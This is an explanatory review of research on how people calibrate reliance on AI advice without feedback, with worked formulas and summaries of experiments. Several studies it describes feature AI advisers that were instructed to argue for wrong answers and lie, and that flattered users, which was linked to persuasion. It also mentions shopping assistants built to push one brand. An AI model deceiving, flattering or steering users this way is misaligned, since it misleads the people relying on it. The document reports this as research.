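# How people calibrate reliance on AI advice when no ground truth is available

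## Reliance, trust and the ways ground truth can be missing

People now consult AI systems about loans, diagnoses, court files and careers, and in many of these cases nothing will later show whether the advice was right. For example, a bank's loan officer may lean towards lending to an applicant who wants to open a shop, while the bank's AI system predicts a default and recommends refusal. If the officer refuses the loan, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. The officer still has to decide how much weight to give the AI's recommendation, both for this application and for later ones.

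Research on this problem distinguishes several terms that people often confuse in everyday speech. Ground truth is the correct answer, as it could be established independently of the adviser and the person advised. The adviser is the AI system or person giving the advice, and the decision-maker is the person receiving it. Reliance is the observable behaviour of acting on advice. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. A decision-maker with calibrated reliance follows advice when it is right and departs from it when it is wrong, as far as the evidence allows. Reliability is how consistently the adviser succeeds at a given kind of task. The bank's system, for example, may be reliable for car loans but not for new shops.

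Trust is an attitude, and it can change separately from reliance. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, point out that researchers mostly measure trust with questionnaires, but measure reliance by observing what people do after seeing a recommendation. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), how much participants said they relied on an AI system correlated only moderately (r = 0.425) with how often they followed its recommendations, accounting for about 18 percent of the variation in behaviour. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies, and in the one that deliberately exposed people to AI errors, reliance fell less than trust ratings did.

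Trust can also drop when the final result is fine. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 participants planned a course schedule with a human adviser. Every final schedule was valid, but participants trusted the adviser less after an error, and they did not trust an AI assistant more when it visibly caught the error. Moral trust is more demanding than reliance because it means expecting an adviser to do the right thing for the right reasons.

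The standard account of how trust should relate to reliability comes from engineering. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. It describes three ways trust should match what a machine can do. Calibration is how well the level of trust matches the machine's capability. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted a faulty navigation system too much and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground, while operators in some paper mills trusted automated controllers too little and rejected them. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability, so someone who trusts a mediocre system almost as much as an excellent one has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function at a particular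 time or to the system as a whole. People can base their trust on the machine's performance, the process by which it works, or the purpose its designers built it for. When ground truth is missing, performance is the hardest to observe, so trust has to rest more on process and purpose.

### Following advice and following it well

Suppose an adviser answers 100 two-option questions and gets 80 right. One person follows every answer and scores 80. Another follows 72 of the 80 right answers and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. With only two options, rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one, so this person also gains 10 points from the wrong answers they rejected and scores 72 + 10 = 82. They over-relied ten times and under-relied eight times, but still scored higher than the first person.

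Someone who also follows 82 answers, but chooses them at random, follows 65.6 right answers and rejects 3.6 wrong ones on average, for a score of 69.2. That is almost 13 points lower at the same rate of following, so the rate alone does not measure calibration. Each departure gains a point if the advice was wrong and loses one if it was right, so departing raises the score only when more than half of the departures are from wrong advice. In the earlier example, 10 of 18 were. Someone who knows only that the adviser is right 80 percent of the time should therefore follow it every time. To depart sensibly, they need further evidence, perhaps their own knowledge of the question, that raises the chance of an error in that case from 20 percent to above 50.

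In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their overall scores rose because they followed the advice more often and it was usually right, so the higher scores are not evidence that explanations helped them tell good advice from bad.

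### The standard experiment

Most of the evidence comes from one design, which psychologists call the judge-advisor system. A person answers a question, sees the advice, and answers again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI and found the design in 20 of them. When the answers are numbers, researchers usually compute the weight of advice, which is the distance the person moved divided by the distance to the advice:

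weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Someone who first guesses 100, is advised 200 and settles on 140 has given the advice a weight of 0.4. When the answers are choices, researchers count how often people switch to the advised answer.

The first answer is there for a reason. If a person and the adviser already agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice or kept their own view, a limit that *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states explicitly. Suppose the person who scored 82 had first answered all 100 questions alone and had agreed with the adviser on 60 of them, 54 times rightly and 6 times wrongly, and afterwards left those answers alone. Only the other 40 questions reveal anything about reliance:

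| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Name | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the adviser | 18 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | 10 |

The person switched to right advice in 18 of 26 cases (69 percent) and rejected wrong advice in 10 of 14 (71 percent). Researchers call these two ratios relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. The table also shows that six of the ten wrong answers this person "followed" were mistakes they had made before seeing any advice.

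Every name in the table depends on an answer key, which the researchers keep from the participants. Without the key, an observer would see 22 switches and 18 refusals to switch but could not tell which were good or bad. The experiments can therefore show how people behave when they are not shown the correct answer, but only on questions that have one. There are other reasons to be careful about applying the results to ordinary life. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies recruited lay people or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI system. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, add that a conversation with a language model has no clear moment when advice arrives, because earlier turns may already have shaped how the person frames the question.

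### A benchmark for how much reliance is right

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build their definition on the cases of disagreement. A person's reliance level is the probability that they choose the AI's answer, given that it differs from their own:

γ = Pr[final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ own answer]

Guo and colleagues compare a person's level of reliance with that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information, draws the correct conclusions from it and picks whichever answer has the higher expected payoff. A person above the ideal level over-relies, and a person below it under-relies. A person can also follow the AI as often as the ideal decision-maker but in the wrong cases, so they split the lost score in two. Let R be the ideal decision-maker's score, B the person's actual score, and Rᵐ the score of an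 ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI as often as the person did. The reliance loss is R − Rᵐ, and the discrimination loss is Rᵐ − B. They divide each loss by the most that the person and the AI together could gain over the better of the two working alone.

In the running example, the person switched to the adviser's answer in 22 of 40 disagreements, so γ is 55 percent. If we generously assume that the questions contain enough information for an ideal decision-maker to settle every disagreement correctly, that decision-maker sides with the adviser in 26 of the 40 (65 percent) and scores 54 + 40 = 94. With only 22 switches, the ideal decision-maker would score 90. The adviser alone scored 80, so the possible gain over the adviser is 14 points. The person scored 82, having lost 4 of those points (29 percent) by following the adviser too rarely and 8 (57 percent) by choosing the wrong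 cases.

Real data can show a similar pattern. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. Participants did follow it more often than the ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions. The main analysis used a generous benchmark like the one above, but a more conservative estimate led to the same conclusions. In another reanalysis, of predictions about re-arrest, people who answered before seeing the advice had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss than people who saw it at once. Standard experiments, which ask for an answer first, may therefore make people's reliance look slightly better than it is in practice, since few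 people outside the laboratory write down their own answer first.

### Judging reliance without the outcome

An ideal decision-maker acts on expectations, so reliance can be judged even when the outcome is never known. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes outcome-graded reliance, which is appropriate if the advice turned out to be right, from strategy-graded reliance, which is appropriate if the adviser was more likely to be right than the person. In the paper's example, two identical loan applications receive the same AI recommendation, but one borrower later defaults and the other repays. Judged by outcome, following the AI was appropriate in only one of the cases, although no one could have told them apart beforehand. Similarly, if a person is right 60 percent of the time and an AI system is right 99.999 percent of the time, an unsure person who follows the AI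 has chosen well even when it errs.

Only strategy grading is available for the loan officer. It depends on the officer's expectation of how accurate they and the adviser are, so a person who misjudges either can follow the strategy faithfully and do worse. Fok and Weld list several bases for this expectation. The simplest is a past record, but deferring on the record alone can never make the pair better than its stronger member. To do better, the decision-maker needs information about the case at hand. For example, photographers who normally leave exposure to the camera override it in snow because they know that snow makes its settings inaccurate. The recommendation itself may also help if the adviser seldom errs in one direction. Fok and Weld argue that explanations help mainly when they let the person check the answer.

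A reliability score, of which accuracy is the most familiar, summarises an adviser's past performance on cases with known answers. Stated confidence is the probability an adviser gives that one particular answer is right. Suppose an adviser states 95 percent confidence on half of its answers and 65 percent on the rest, and is right exactly that often. Its accuracy is 80 percent. A decision-maker can use the accuracy to judge how much to rely on the adviser in general, and the stated confidence to see which half of the answers to check more carefully. The score can mislead because it may come from cases unlike the present one. Stated confidence can mislead because an adviser can state 95 percent without justification, and nobody can detect this from a single answer.

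### How ground truth goes missing

The evidence available for judging AI advice depends on why the ground truth is missing. Sometimes it is only delayed. A judge who asks an AI system whether a defendant will be re-arrested within two years must decide long before the two years are up. The judge lacks feedback (learning the correct answer after deciding), and people calibrate their reliance poorly without it. But the court can test the system on older cases whose outcomes are known, provided that policing and the population have not changed much since. A single late outcome is weaker evidence than it looks, because re-arrest also depends on chance events that no case file contains.

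In the loan officer's case, the bank could find out whether refused applicants would repay only by lending to them and bearing the defaults, which would cost too much to do for all of them. It might lend to a small random sample to learn how often the system refuses good customers. For some tasks, checking an answer is far easier than finding one. In Fok and Weld's example, an AI system reports that there is a way through a maze and draws it, and a person can confirm this in moments by tracing the line. If the line runs through a wall, though, the person still doesn't know whether a path exists.

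Ground truth can also be missing because people dispute it. Experienced moderators who read the same online comment may disagree about whether it is abusive, and no further fact about the comment will settle it. A decision-maker can still learn from how much the moderators disagree and whose verdicts the AI's advice tends to match, but any accuracy figure will depend on whose verdicts count as correct.

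Some questions have no correct answer, such as whether to give up a secure job to care for a parent. Someone who asks an AI system this can still check the facts in its advice, such as pension rules, and whether the advice fits what they say they care about. Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging such reliance by whether the person reached their goal and how they fared, if necessary weeks later. This helps identify over-reliance, which they would define as relying on the system and not getting the desired outcome. It helps less with under-reliance, because identifying that requires knowing that the rejected advice would have worked, and the person never sees what would have happened if they had followed it.

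A task is novel when no record exists of the adviser's performance on it. For example, a museum might ask an AI system how to store an object made of a plastic that no conservator has treated before. There is a right answer, and the object's condition may reveal it in twenty years, but there are no past cases from which to estimate the system's reliability today. The museum can look at how the system did on related plastics, test a spare fragment, and check the steps of the advice that rest on known chemistry. The conservators have to judge for themselves how similar the related plastics are, and therefore how much weight to give the system's record on them.

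## What people do when nobody tells them whether the advice was right

Most people who open a chatbot have no good estimate of how reliable it is. They start with an expectation, and without feedback they can correct it using only the advice itself and their own knowledge. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test whether people correct their expectations. They mostly did not, although the experiments made this harder than it often is in ordinary life.

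### A record that nobody confirms

In the first two experiments, psychology students answered 30 questions, each with two options and a known correct answer, most of them about physics, probability or logic. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone in a canoe moves a rock from the canoe into the water. It falls, because the rock displaces its own weight in water while it is in the canoe, but only its own volume once it sinks. In a pretest, only 19 percent of students got this right. Across all 30 questions, the participants did no better than guessing.

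Each student then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message and answered them again. The adviser was GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI. The researchers gave it an answer to argue for in each conversation and allowed it to lie. The students knew only that the adviser might not always be correct. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it disagreed with the student on a question the student had felt unsure about, and the researchers counted how many students switched to its answer.

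In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after every conversation. In the test, 95 percent of them adopted the adviser's answer if the adviser had always been right, 80 percent if it had been right half the time, and 61 percent if it had always been wrong. In the second experiment, 128 students got no feedback, and the figures were 90, 88 and 89 percent, so students followed an adviser that had given four wrong answers in a row about as often as one that had always been right.

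These figures are high partly because of the choice of question. In the first experiment's test, the students' average confidence was 21 on a scale from 0 (undecided) to 100 (certain). That amounts to about a 60 percent chance of being right, so about 40 percent would have switched by chance alone. Switching was also sometimes correct, since the adviser argued for the correct answer in about half of the test conversations.

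A third experiment assigned 420 students to feedback or no feedback at random and made persuasion much harder. The test question was now the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer, so every switch was over-reliance. About half of the students had conversations as before. The others saw only a one-line hint naming the supposedly correct answer. The shares who adopted the adviser's answer in the test were:

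| Experiment and form of advice | Feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second, conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third, conversation | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Third, conversation | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| Third, one-line hint | Yes | 25% | not tested | 6% |
| Third, one-line hint | No | 19% | not tested | 16% |

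The gap between 38 and 48 percent could easily be due to chance, so the third experiment again found no calibration without feedback. With feedback, the adviser's record made a large difference in both directions. Students who had watched the adviser be right four times were more willing to give up a correct answer (67 percent) than students who had received the same good advice without confirmation (38 percent). The feedback harmed their results, but giving more weight to an adviser with four confirmed successes was a reasonable strategy, which the researchers had arranged to fail on the fifth question.

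Conversations persuaded 42 percent of students overall, and hints persuaded 17 percent. A good record did not increase persuasion significantly more in conversations than in hints, so there was no clear evidence that rapport built in conversation makes a good record count for more. Jones and colleagues conclude that students may simply have learned how well the adviser's answer predicted the correct one, as they would with any signal. With only 39 to 61 students in each of the eight groups, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of rapport.

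The study's most important limit is that the researchers balanced how often each adviser agreed with the student. In the first four conversations, each student discussed two questions they had confidently got right and two they had confidently got wrong. The always-right adviser agreed on the first pair and disagreed on the second, and the always-wrong adviser did the reverse. Each adviser therefore agreed twice and disagreed twice on questions the student felt equally sure about, so the student could identify the bad adviser only by the quality of its arguments. Outside the laboratory, a person who knows a subject will disagree more often with a bad adviser than with a good one, and earlier experiments with human advisers did find some calibration without feedback.

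The experiments also have more familiar limits. The students came from one American university, had five short conversations in a single session and earned nothing for correct answers. OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4.5. An adviser told to persuade people may be more or less convincing than one that gives wrong advice by mistake. The fourth experiment used a newer model and a broader group of adults, but its participants always received feedback, so the finding about missing feedback still comes only from students using GPT-4.5.

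### Trust starts high

Jones and colleagues found that reliance was high in the first conversation and fell only when feedback exposed errors. They had expected students to be wary at first and to defer only once the adviser had proved reliable. The fourth experiment looked at this directly with 386 adults recruited online. Some discussed the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5, and others with a fellow participant whom the researchers had told to argue for an assigned answer. Participants weren't told which kind of adviser they had, but 94 percent of those talking to the AI guessed correctly.

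When people disagreed with their adviser in the first conversation, they switched to the adviser's answer 83 percent of the time if it was an AI and 50 percent if it was a human. Across all conversations, people ended up with the AI's answer 83 percent of the time and the human's 65 percent. A good record also increased people's reliance on AI advisers more than on human ones. In the test, 90 percent sided with an AI adviser that had always been right and 55 percent with one that had been right half the time, compared with 51 and 45 percent for human advisers.

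One likely reason is that the human advisers often defended correct answers badly. They made false statements in 35 percent of the conversations in which they defended the correct answer, compared with about 5 percent for the AI. One told a partner that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. These advisers were ordinary participants, often defending answers they hadn't chosen, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether people would trust an AI system over a doctor or an engineer.

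A confirmed record seems to increase people's trust in an AI, particularly when the AI contradicts something they feel sure of, so the claim that people lose trust in AI but do not gain it needs some qualification. After four confirmed successes, the AI's persuasion rate rose from 83 to 90 percent. The change was not significant, but a rate of 83 percent leaves little room to rise. That starting rate also came mostly from conversations in which the AI argued for the truth, which makes persuasion easier. Against a fairer baseline, in which it argued for true and false answers equally often, the rate rose from 74 to 90 percent, which was just significant. The third experiment showed a larger rise, from 38 to 67 percent. However, people can also believe an AI adviser that has no record.

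Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, measured the starting expectation. Their 545 participants read transcripts of a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two of them were lying. Participants guessed who was telling the truth in five transcripts, then saw an AI system's guess for each and could switch to it. They could earn three dollars for a correct final guess. The AI's guesses came from GPT-4, and the researchers chose transcripts so that the AI was right in one, two or three of the five. Only half of the participants learned this accuracy before deciding whether to switch.

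Participants who did not know the AI's accuracy switched to its guess in 22, 24 and 25 percent of transcripts when the adviser was 20, 40 and 60 percent accurate, respectively, and these rates are statistically indistinguishable. When asked how many of the five guesses the AI had got right, people typically answered three, whichever adviser they had seen. They relied on each adviser as if it were 60 percent accurate, which served them well only with the adviser that was. The most accurate adviser raised their accuracy by about ten percentage points, while the least accurate one lowered it by five, from about 31 to 26 percent.

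Participants who knew the accuracy switched to the worst adviser in only 14 percent of transcripts, and their own accuracy did not fall. Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that disclosure prevents the loss of accuracy. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because the informed group started about six points below the uninformed group, a difference the researchers attribute to chance, and both groups finished at about 25 percent. The fall in switching from 22 to 14 percent is stronger evidence that disclosure changed behaviour.

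Participants in the same experiment also relied too little on the best adviser. Accepting all of its guesses would have given them a score of 60 percent, but they scored 48 percent without disclosure and 46 percent with it. They had estimated their own chance of being right at about 60 percent, when it was below 40, so they had little reason to defer to an adviser they thought no better than themselves. People therefore default to a fixed level of reliance, which is too high for a bad adviser and can be too low for a good one.

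### Doubting the claim but not the adviser

People can partly distinguish good arguments from bad ones. In the first conversations of the experiments by Jones and colleagues, before the advisers had a track record, AI advisers persuaded 82 percent of the people they disagreed with when they argued for the correct answer and 60 percent when they argued for the wrong one. This gap grew with people's initial confidence, from about one percentage point at a confidence of 50 on the 100-point scale to about 17 at 90. It appeared only in conversation. Hints without arguments moved people towards false answers as readily as towards true ones, perhaps because they offered no reasoning to check for flaws.

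This protects people less than it seems to, because they mostly consult an adviser when they are unsure. Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to the truth, since 45 percent of the answers they gave with a confidence of 90 or more were wrong.

The students who got no feedback doubted particular claims but did not go on to doubt the adviser. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, they accepted the always-wrong adviser's answer in 53 percent of disagreements and the always-right adviser's in 83 percent. In the fifth conversation they followed both about equally. Afterwards they rated how often each adviser had been wrong on a seven-point scale, giving the always-right adviser a 3 and the always-wrong adviser a 4, so some of them had evidently noticed the difference without acting on it. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough to keep their own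 answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

Even with feedback, people could not tell why an adviser was wrong. On average, students in the first experiment rated the likelihood that the always-wrong adviser had made mistakes at 5.7 out of seven, and the likelihood that it had been instructed to mislead them at 5.9. It had in fact been instructed to mislead them, and the model could have answered correctly if asked to. The distinction matters because honest mistakes may go in either direction, while a shopping assistant built to promote one brand will err in that brand's favour. Someone who attributes those errors to honest mistakes will not know which of the assistant's recommendations to distrust.

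To see what made an adviser persuasive, the researchers had a language model label all 3,563 conversations for features such as flattery, appeals to authority and false statements, and checked a sample of its labels against their own. When they analysed the features together, only flattery and misleading statements were associated with persuasion. The odds of persuasion were about two and a half times as high when the adviser's opening message contained flattery, even after allowing for how the person had opened the conversation. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the persuasion. GPT-5 flattered people in 8 percent of conversations, compared with 40 percent for GPT-4.5 on the same questions, and still persuaded most people, so flattery can be only part of the explanation. People who described themselves as knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability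 were no harder to persuade, but those who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade.

### When accuracy pays

The students in these experiments had no money at stake, so they may not have tried very hard. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested this with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot that, unknown to them, gave the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, with a short justification either way. In the first study, people without the chatbot solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71.0 percent when its answer was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers about 80 percent of the time. Their overall confidence was 12 points higher than that of people working alone, and it was not significantly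 lower among those who had received more wrong answers.

A later study paid some participants for each correct answer and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 percent among people who got neither money nor feedback, and accepted slightly more of its right ones. This supports the finding that feedback improves calibration, although the same people received both, so the effect of feedback can't be separated from that of money. Wrong advice still harmed their performance. They solved 64.2 percent of the puzzles unaided and 45.5 percent when the chatbot was wrong, a larger gap than in the other group (42.4 and 30.7 percent).

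Puzzles and two-option questions push people towards giving an answer, but in life people can often decline to judge. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that AI advice makes people much less likely to decline. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without access to the AI declined to answer 36 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for people with access. Where no money was at stake, access cut correct answers from 27.5 to 9.2 percent. In the experiment that measured confidence, access raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100. The effect was just as strong when the advice appeared on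 the screen without people asking for it.

Small payments helped a little. In the third of these studies, some participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and lost nothing by declining. Without AI advice, they declined 41 percent of the time and were right 27 percent of the time, which works out to a loss of about 3 cents over the six questions. With advice available, they declined 8 percent of the time and were right 16 percent, a loss of about 36 cents.

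The advice in these experiments was far worse than the advice people normally get. Several leading models often answered most of the film questions correctly, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when advice is usually right. If they do, that would often be sensible. The result still matters for unverifiable advice, because people receiving it cannot tell whether it is usually right or as bad as the advice in the experiments.

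### How slowly expectations move

Feedback does not guarantee calibration either. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed data from 240 people who used AI advice on 30 tasks each, in grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After every task, they learned whether the AI had been right and then estimated how likely it was to be right in future. The estimate did not change in 67.3 percent of cases.

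Some of this may be reasonable. The analysis compares people with a standard rule for updating a belief about how often something succeeds:

new estimate = (S × old estimate + successes) / (S + successes + failures)

Here S is the number of past observations that the old estimate counts as. Suppose someone expects an AI adviser to be right 80 percent of the time, as firmly as if they had seen ten results. One success should raise the estimate to 9/11, or 82 percent, but few people would bother to move a slider by two points. One failure should lower it to 8/11, or 73 percent, which is harder to overlook. Biswas and colleagues found that people were more likely to change their estimates when the outcome was more surprising, and that when they did, they changed them by nearly as much as the rule requires. They caution that people who report the same estimate may have changed their minds slightly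 or may be rounding.

The rule also helps explain why 61 percent of students still followed an adviser after watching it fail four times. Starting from the same expectation, four failures lower the estimate to 8/14, or 57 percent. The students thought they had about a 60 percent chance of being right on their own, so following the adviser seemed almost as good. If the initial expectation had been worth only two observations, the estimate would have fallen to 27 percent, far below what they expected of themselves. People's reliance on an AI system therefore depends heavily on how firmly they hold their first impression of it, and that reliance may be misplaced if they never had good evidence for the impression.

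### Before taking advice that nobody will check

People who can't check the advice they get should expect to follow it about as readily from a bad adviser as from a good one. Feeling convinced afterwards is weak evidence that the advice is right, since people in these experiments felt more confident after consulting advisers that were often or nearly always wrong. It helps to write down an answer, and how sure one is of it, before asking. People who start out unsure have little protection against a well-argued falsehood. They should decide in advance whether they can leave the question open and, if they can, should not settle it just because the reply is fluent.

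If the adviser defends a claim that the person has good grounds to think false, the person should also rely less on its next answer about a similar subject. The students without feedback did not do this. Asking for only an answer, without discussion, would probably make the adviser less persuasive, but it would also remove the arguments in which a knowledgeable person might find the error.

Using a system for a long time doesn't show people how accurate it is if they rarely learn the outcomes. A loan officer who has used the bank's system for a year may have seen a thousand recommendations but learned the outcome of very few refusals. If the officer behaves like the students, the system will influence their decisions about as much at the end of the year as at the beginning, whether it wrongly refuses one good customer in fifty or one in three. The officer could instead ask the bank how the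 system performed on older loans whose outcomes are known, and use that figure as a starting point for deciding how much to rely on it.

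## Using what you already know to test the adviser

People who never learn whether advice was right can still compare it with what they already know. If a loan officer knows that an applicant's accounts are forged and the bank's system rates the applicant as safe, the officer has a reason to trust the system less without waiting for a default. Agreement is also evidence, because an adviser whose answers keep matching those of a well-informed person is probably accurate, as long as it isn't copying that person's answers.

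### What ten agreements are worth

Suppose a person answers two-option questions correctly with probability c, and an adviser answers them correctly with probability r. They agree when both are right, which has probability cr. They also agree when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − c)(1 − r), because with two options there is only one wrong answer to give. So:

P(agree) = cr + (1 − c)(1 − r)

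Multiplying the probabilities assumes the errors are independent, meaning the adviser is no more likely to be wrong on questions the person gets wrong than on questions the person gets right.

Suppose the person wants to know whether the adviser is right 90 percent or 60 percent of the time, and initially thinks the two equally likely. If the person is right 95 percent of the time, they will agree with the better adviser on 86 percent of questions and with the worse one on 59 percent. Each agreement multiplies the odds in favour of the better adviser by 86/59, or about 1.46, so ten agreements in a row raise the odds to about 43 to 1. If the person is right only 55 percent of the time, they will agree with the two advisers almost equally often, and ten agreements raise the odds to just 1.8 to 1.

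Copying also weakens the evidence. If the adviser repeats the person's answer half the time and answers independently otherwise, the chance of agreement is ½ + ½[cr + (1 − c)(1 − r)], and the earlier figure of 43 falls to about 5.

| Situation | Agreement with the 90% adviser | Agreement with the 60% adviser | Odds after ten agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right 95% of the time | 86% | 59% | 43 to 1 |
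| Person right 55% of the time | 54% | 51% | 1.8 to 1 |
| Person right 95% of the time, adviser echoes half the time | 93% | 79.5% | 4.8 to 1 |

Disagreements are rarer than agreements, and each one is stronger evidence. For the person who is right 95 percent of the time, one disagreement favours the worse adviser by 41 to 14, or about 3 to 1, which cancels almost three agreements.

Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the adviser's accuracy from the observed rate of agreement, A:

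r = (A − (1 − c)) / (2c − 1)

Someone who is right 70 percent of the time will agree with a 90 percent adviser on only 66 percent of questions, so treating the agreement rate as the adviser's accuracy would underestimate it by 24 points. An estimate that corrects for the person's own errors becomes less reliable as their accuracy approaches 50 percent. If they are right 55 percent of the time, an error of three points in the agreement rate becomes an error of 30 points in the adviser's estimated accuracy. At 50 percent, the adviser's accuracy can't be estimated this way, because a person who guesses agrees with every adviser half of the time.

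The students who failed to spot a bad adviser without feedback were in this position. Because Jones and colleagues balanced the questions, c was exactly 0.5, and the students could learn nothing about the adviser from whether it agreed with them. A less balanced selection might not have helped much, since people were right only 55 percent of the time even when they felt at least 90 percent sure, which puts them in the table's second row.

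Questions with more options are better tests because two parties who are both wrong are less likely to pick the same wrong answer. With four options and mistakes spread evenly over the three wrong ones, ten agreements give even the person who is right 55 percent of the time odds of about 15 to 1. Real mistakes tend to cluster on one tempting answer, which lowers these odds.

### People do learn from agreement

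Older experiments found that people can learn about an adviser without feedback. In one from 2000, which Jones and colleagues describe, Yaniv and Kleinberger asked people to guess the years of historical events, such as the signing of the US constitution, and then gave them an adviser's best guess and range. People adjusted to the quality of the advice without being told the correct dates, and Yaniv and Kleinberger suggested three clues that people might have used. A range from 1100 to 2020 shows that the adviser has little idea. A guess of 1450 is absurd to anyone who knows roughly when the United States began. A guess of 1778 may sound right to someone who half remembers the date.

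Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, tested learning from agreement under tighter control. In their first experiment, 46 people saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds and judged which box held more. The computer adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 71 percent of the time. After each judgement, one of four recorded voices gave an opinion, introduced with either "I'm sure" or "I think". Two of these advisers were right 80 percent of the time and two 60 percent. In each pair, one adviser was always right when she was sure, while the other's confidence was unrelated to her accuracy. Each participant heard each adviser 100 times, and half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong.

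Participants without this feedback still gave more weight to the accurate advisers and to those whose confidence was informative. Their trust ratings showed the same pattern, though less clearly. Pescetelli and Yeung found no reliable difference between people with and without feedback, but with only 23 people in each group, the researchers could have missed a moderate one.

Counting agreements alone would have been a slow way to learn this. By the formula, the better advisers should have agreed with these participants about 62 percent of the time and the worse ones about 54 percent. A typical run of 100 encounters with a better adviser therefore favours the right conclusion by less than 4 to 1. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people also use their own confidence. If someone is 80 percent sure and the adviser disagrees, they treat the advice as 20 percent likely to be right, and if the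 adviser agrees, as 80 percent likely. In the researchers' simulations, trust then moves a tenth of the way towards that figure:

new trust = old trust + 0.1 × (estimated chance that the advice was right − old trust)

If a person starts with 50 percent trust in an adviser, agreement on an answer they are 95 percent sure of raises that trust to 54.5 percent, while agreement on an answer they are 55 percent sure of raises it only to 50.5 percent. Across the researchers' three experiments, a model that used confidence this way fit the behavior of people without feedback slightly better than a model that only counted agreements.

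### Agreement can matter more than accuracy

People treat agreement with a machine in much the same way. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, asked 301 online workers to predict whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their date again. For the first 20 cases, the researchers chose ones where earlier participants had felt sure and had mostly given the same answer, which was right in 14 cases. A predictive model agreed with this majority answer in 20, 14 or 8 of the cases, depending on the group, but was right in 14 cases in every group. The workers received no feedback.

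On ten later cases that people tended to feel unsure about, every group saw the same predictions from its model. People switched to the model's predictions more if it had agreed with them the most on earlier cases than if it had agreed the least, by about half a standard deviation. They also believed the high-agreement model was more accurate, although all three models had performed equally well. That model had been wrong on all six cases that the majority got wrong, while the low-agreement model had been right on those six and wrong on six others. The low-agreement model would have been more useful to anyone who could tell which of its disagreements were correct.

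In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin told each person after the first 20 cases that the model had been right either 50 or 80 percent of the time. Reliance then depended on the stated accuracy, and earlier agreement no longer had a clear effect. Among people told 80 percent, those who had often disagreed with the model seemed to rely on it slightly more, although this could be chance. Lu and Yin suggest that these people had begun to doubt themselves. The agreement formula supports such doubt, because someone who agrees with an independent 80 percent adviser only half of the time must be guessing.

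Lu and Yin's participants had learned only how often the models agreed with them, and they treated this as accuracy. This helps to reconcile the older findings with the newer one. In the first dot experiment, agreement was a fair guide to accuracy, and people came to favour the better advisers. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues arranged, agreement did not indicate accuracy.

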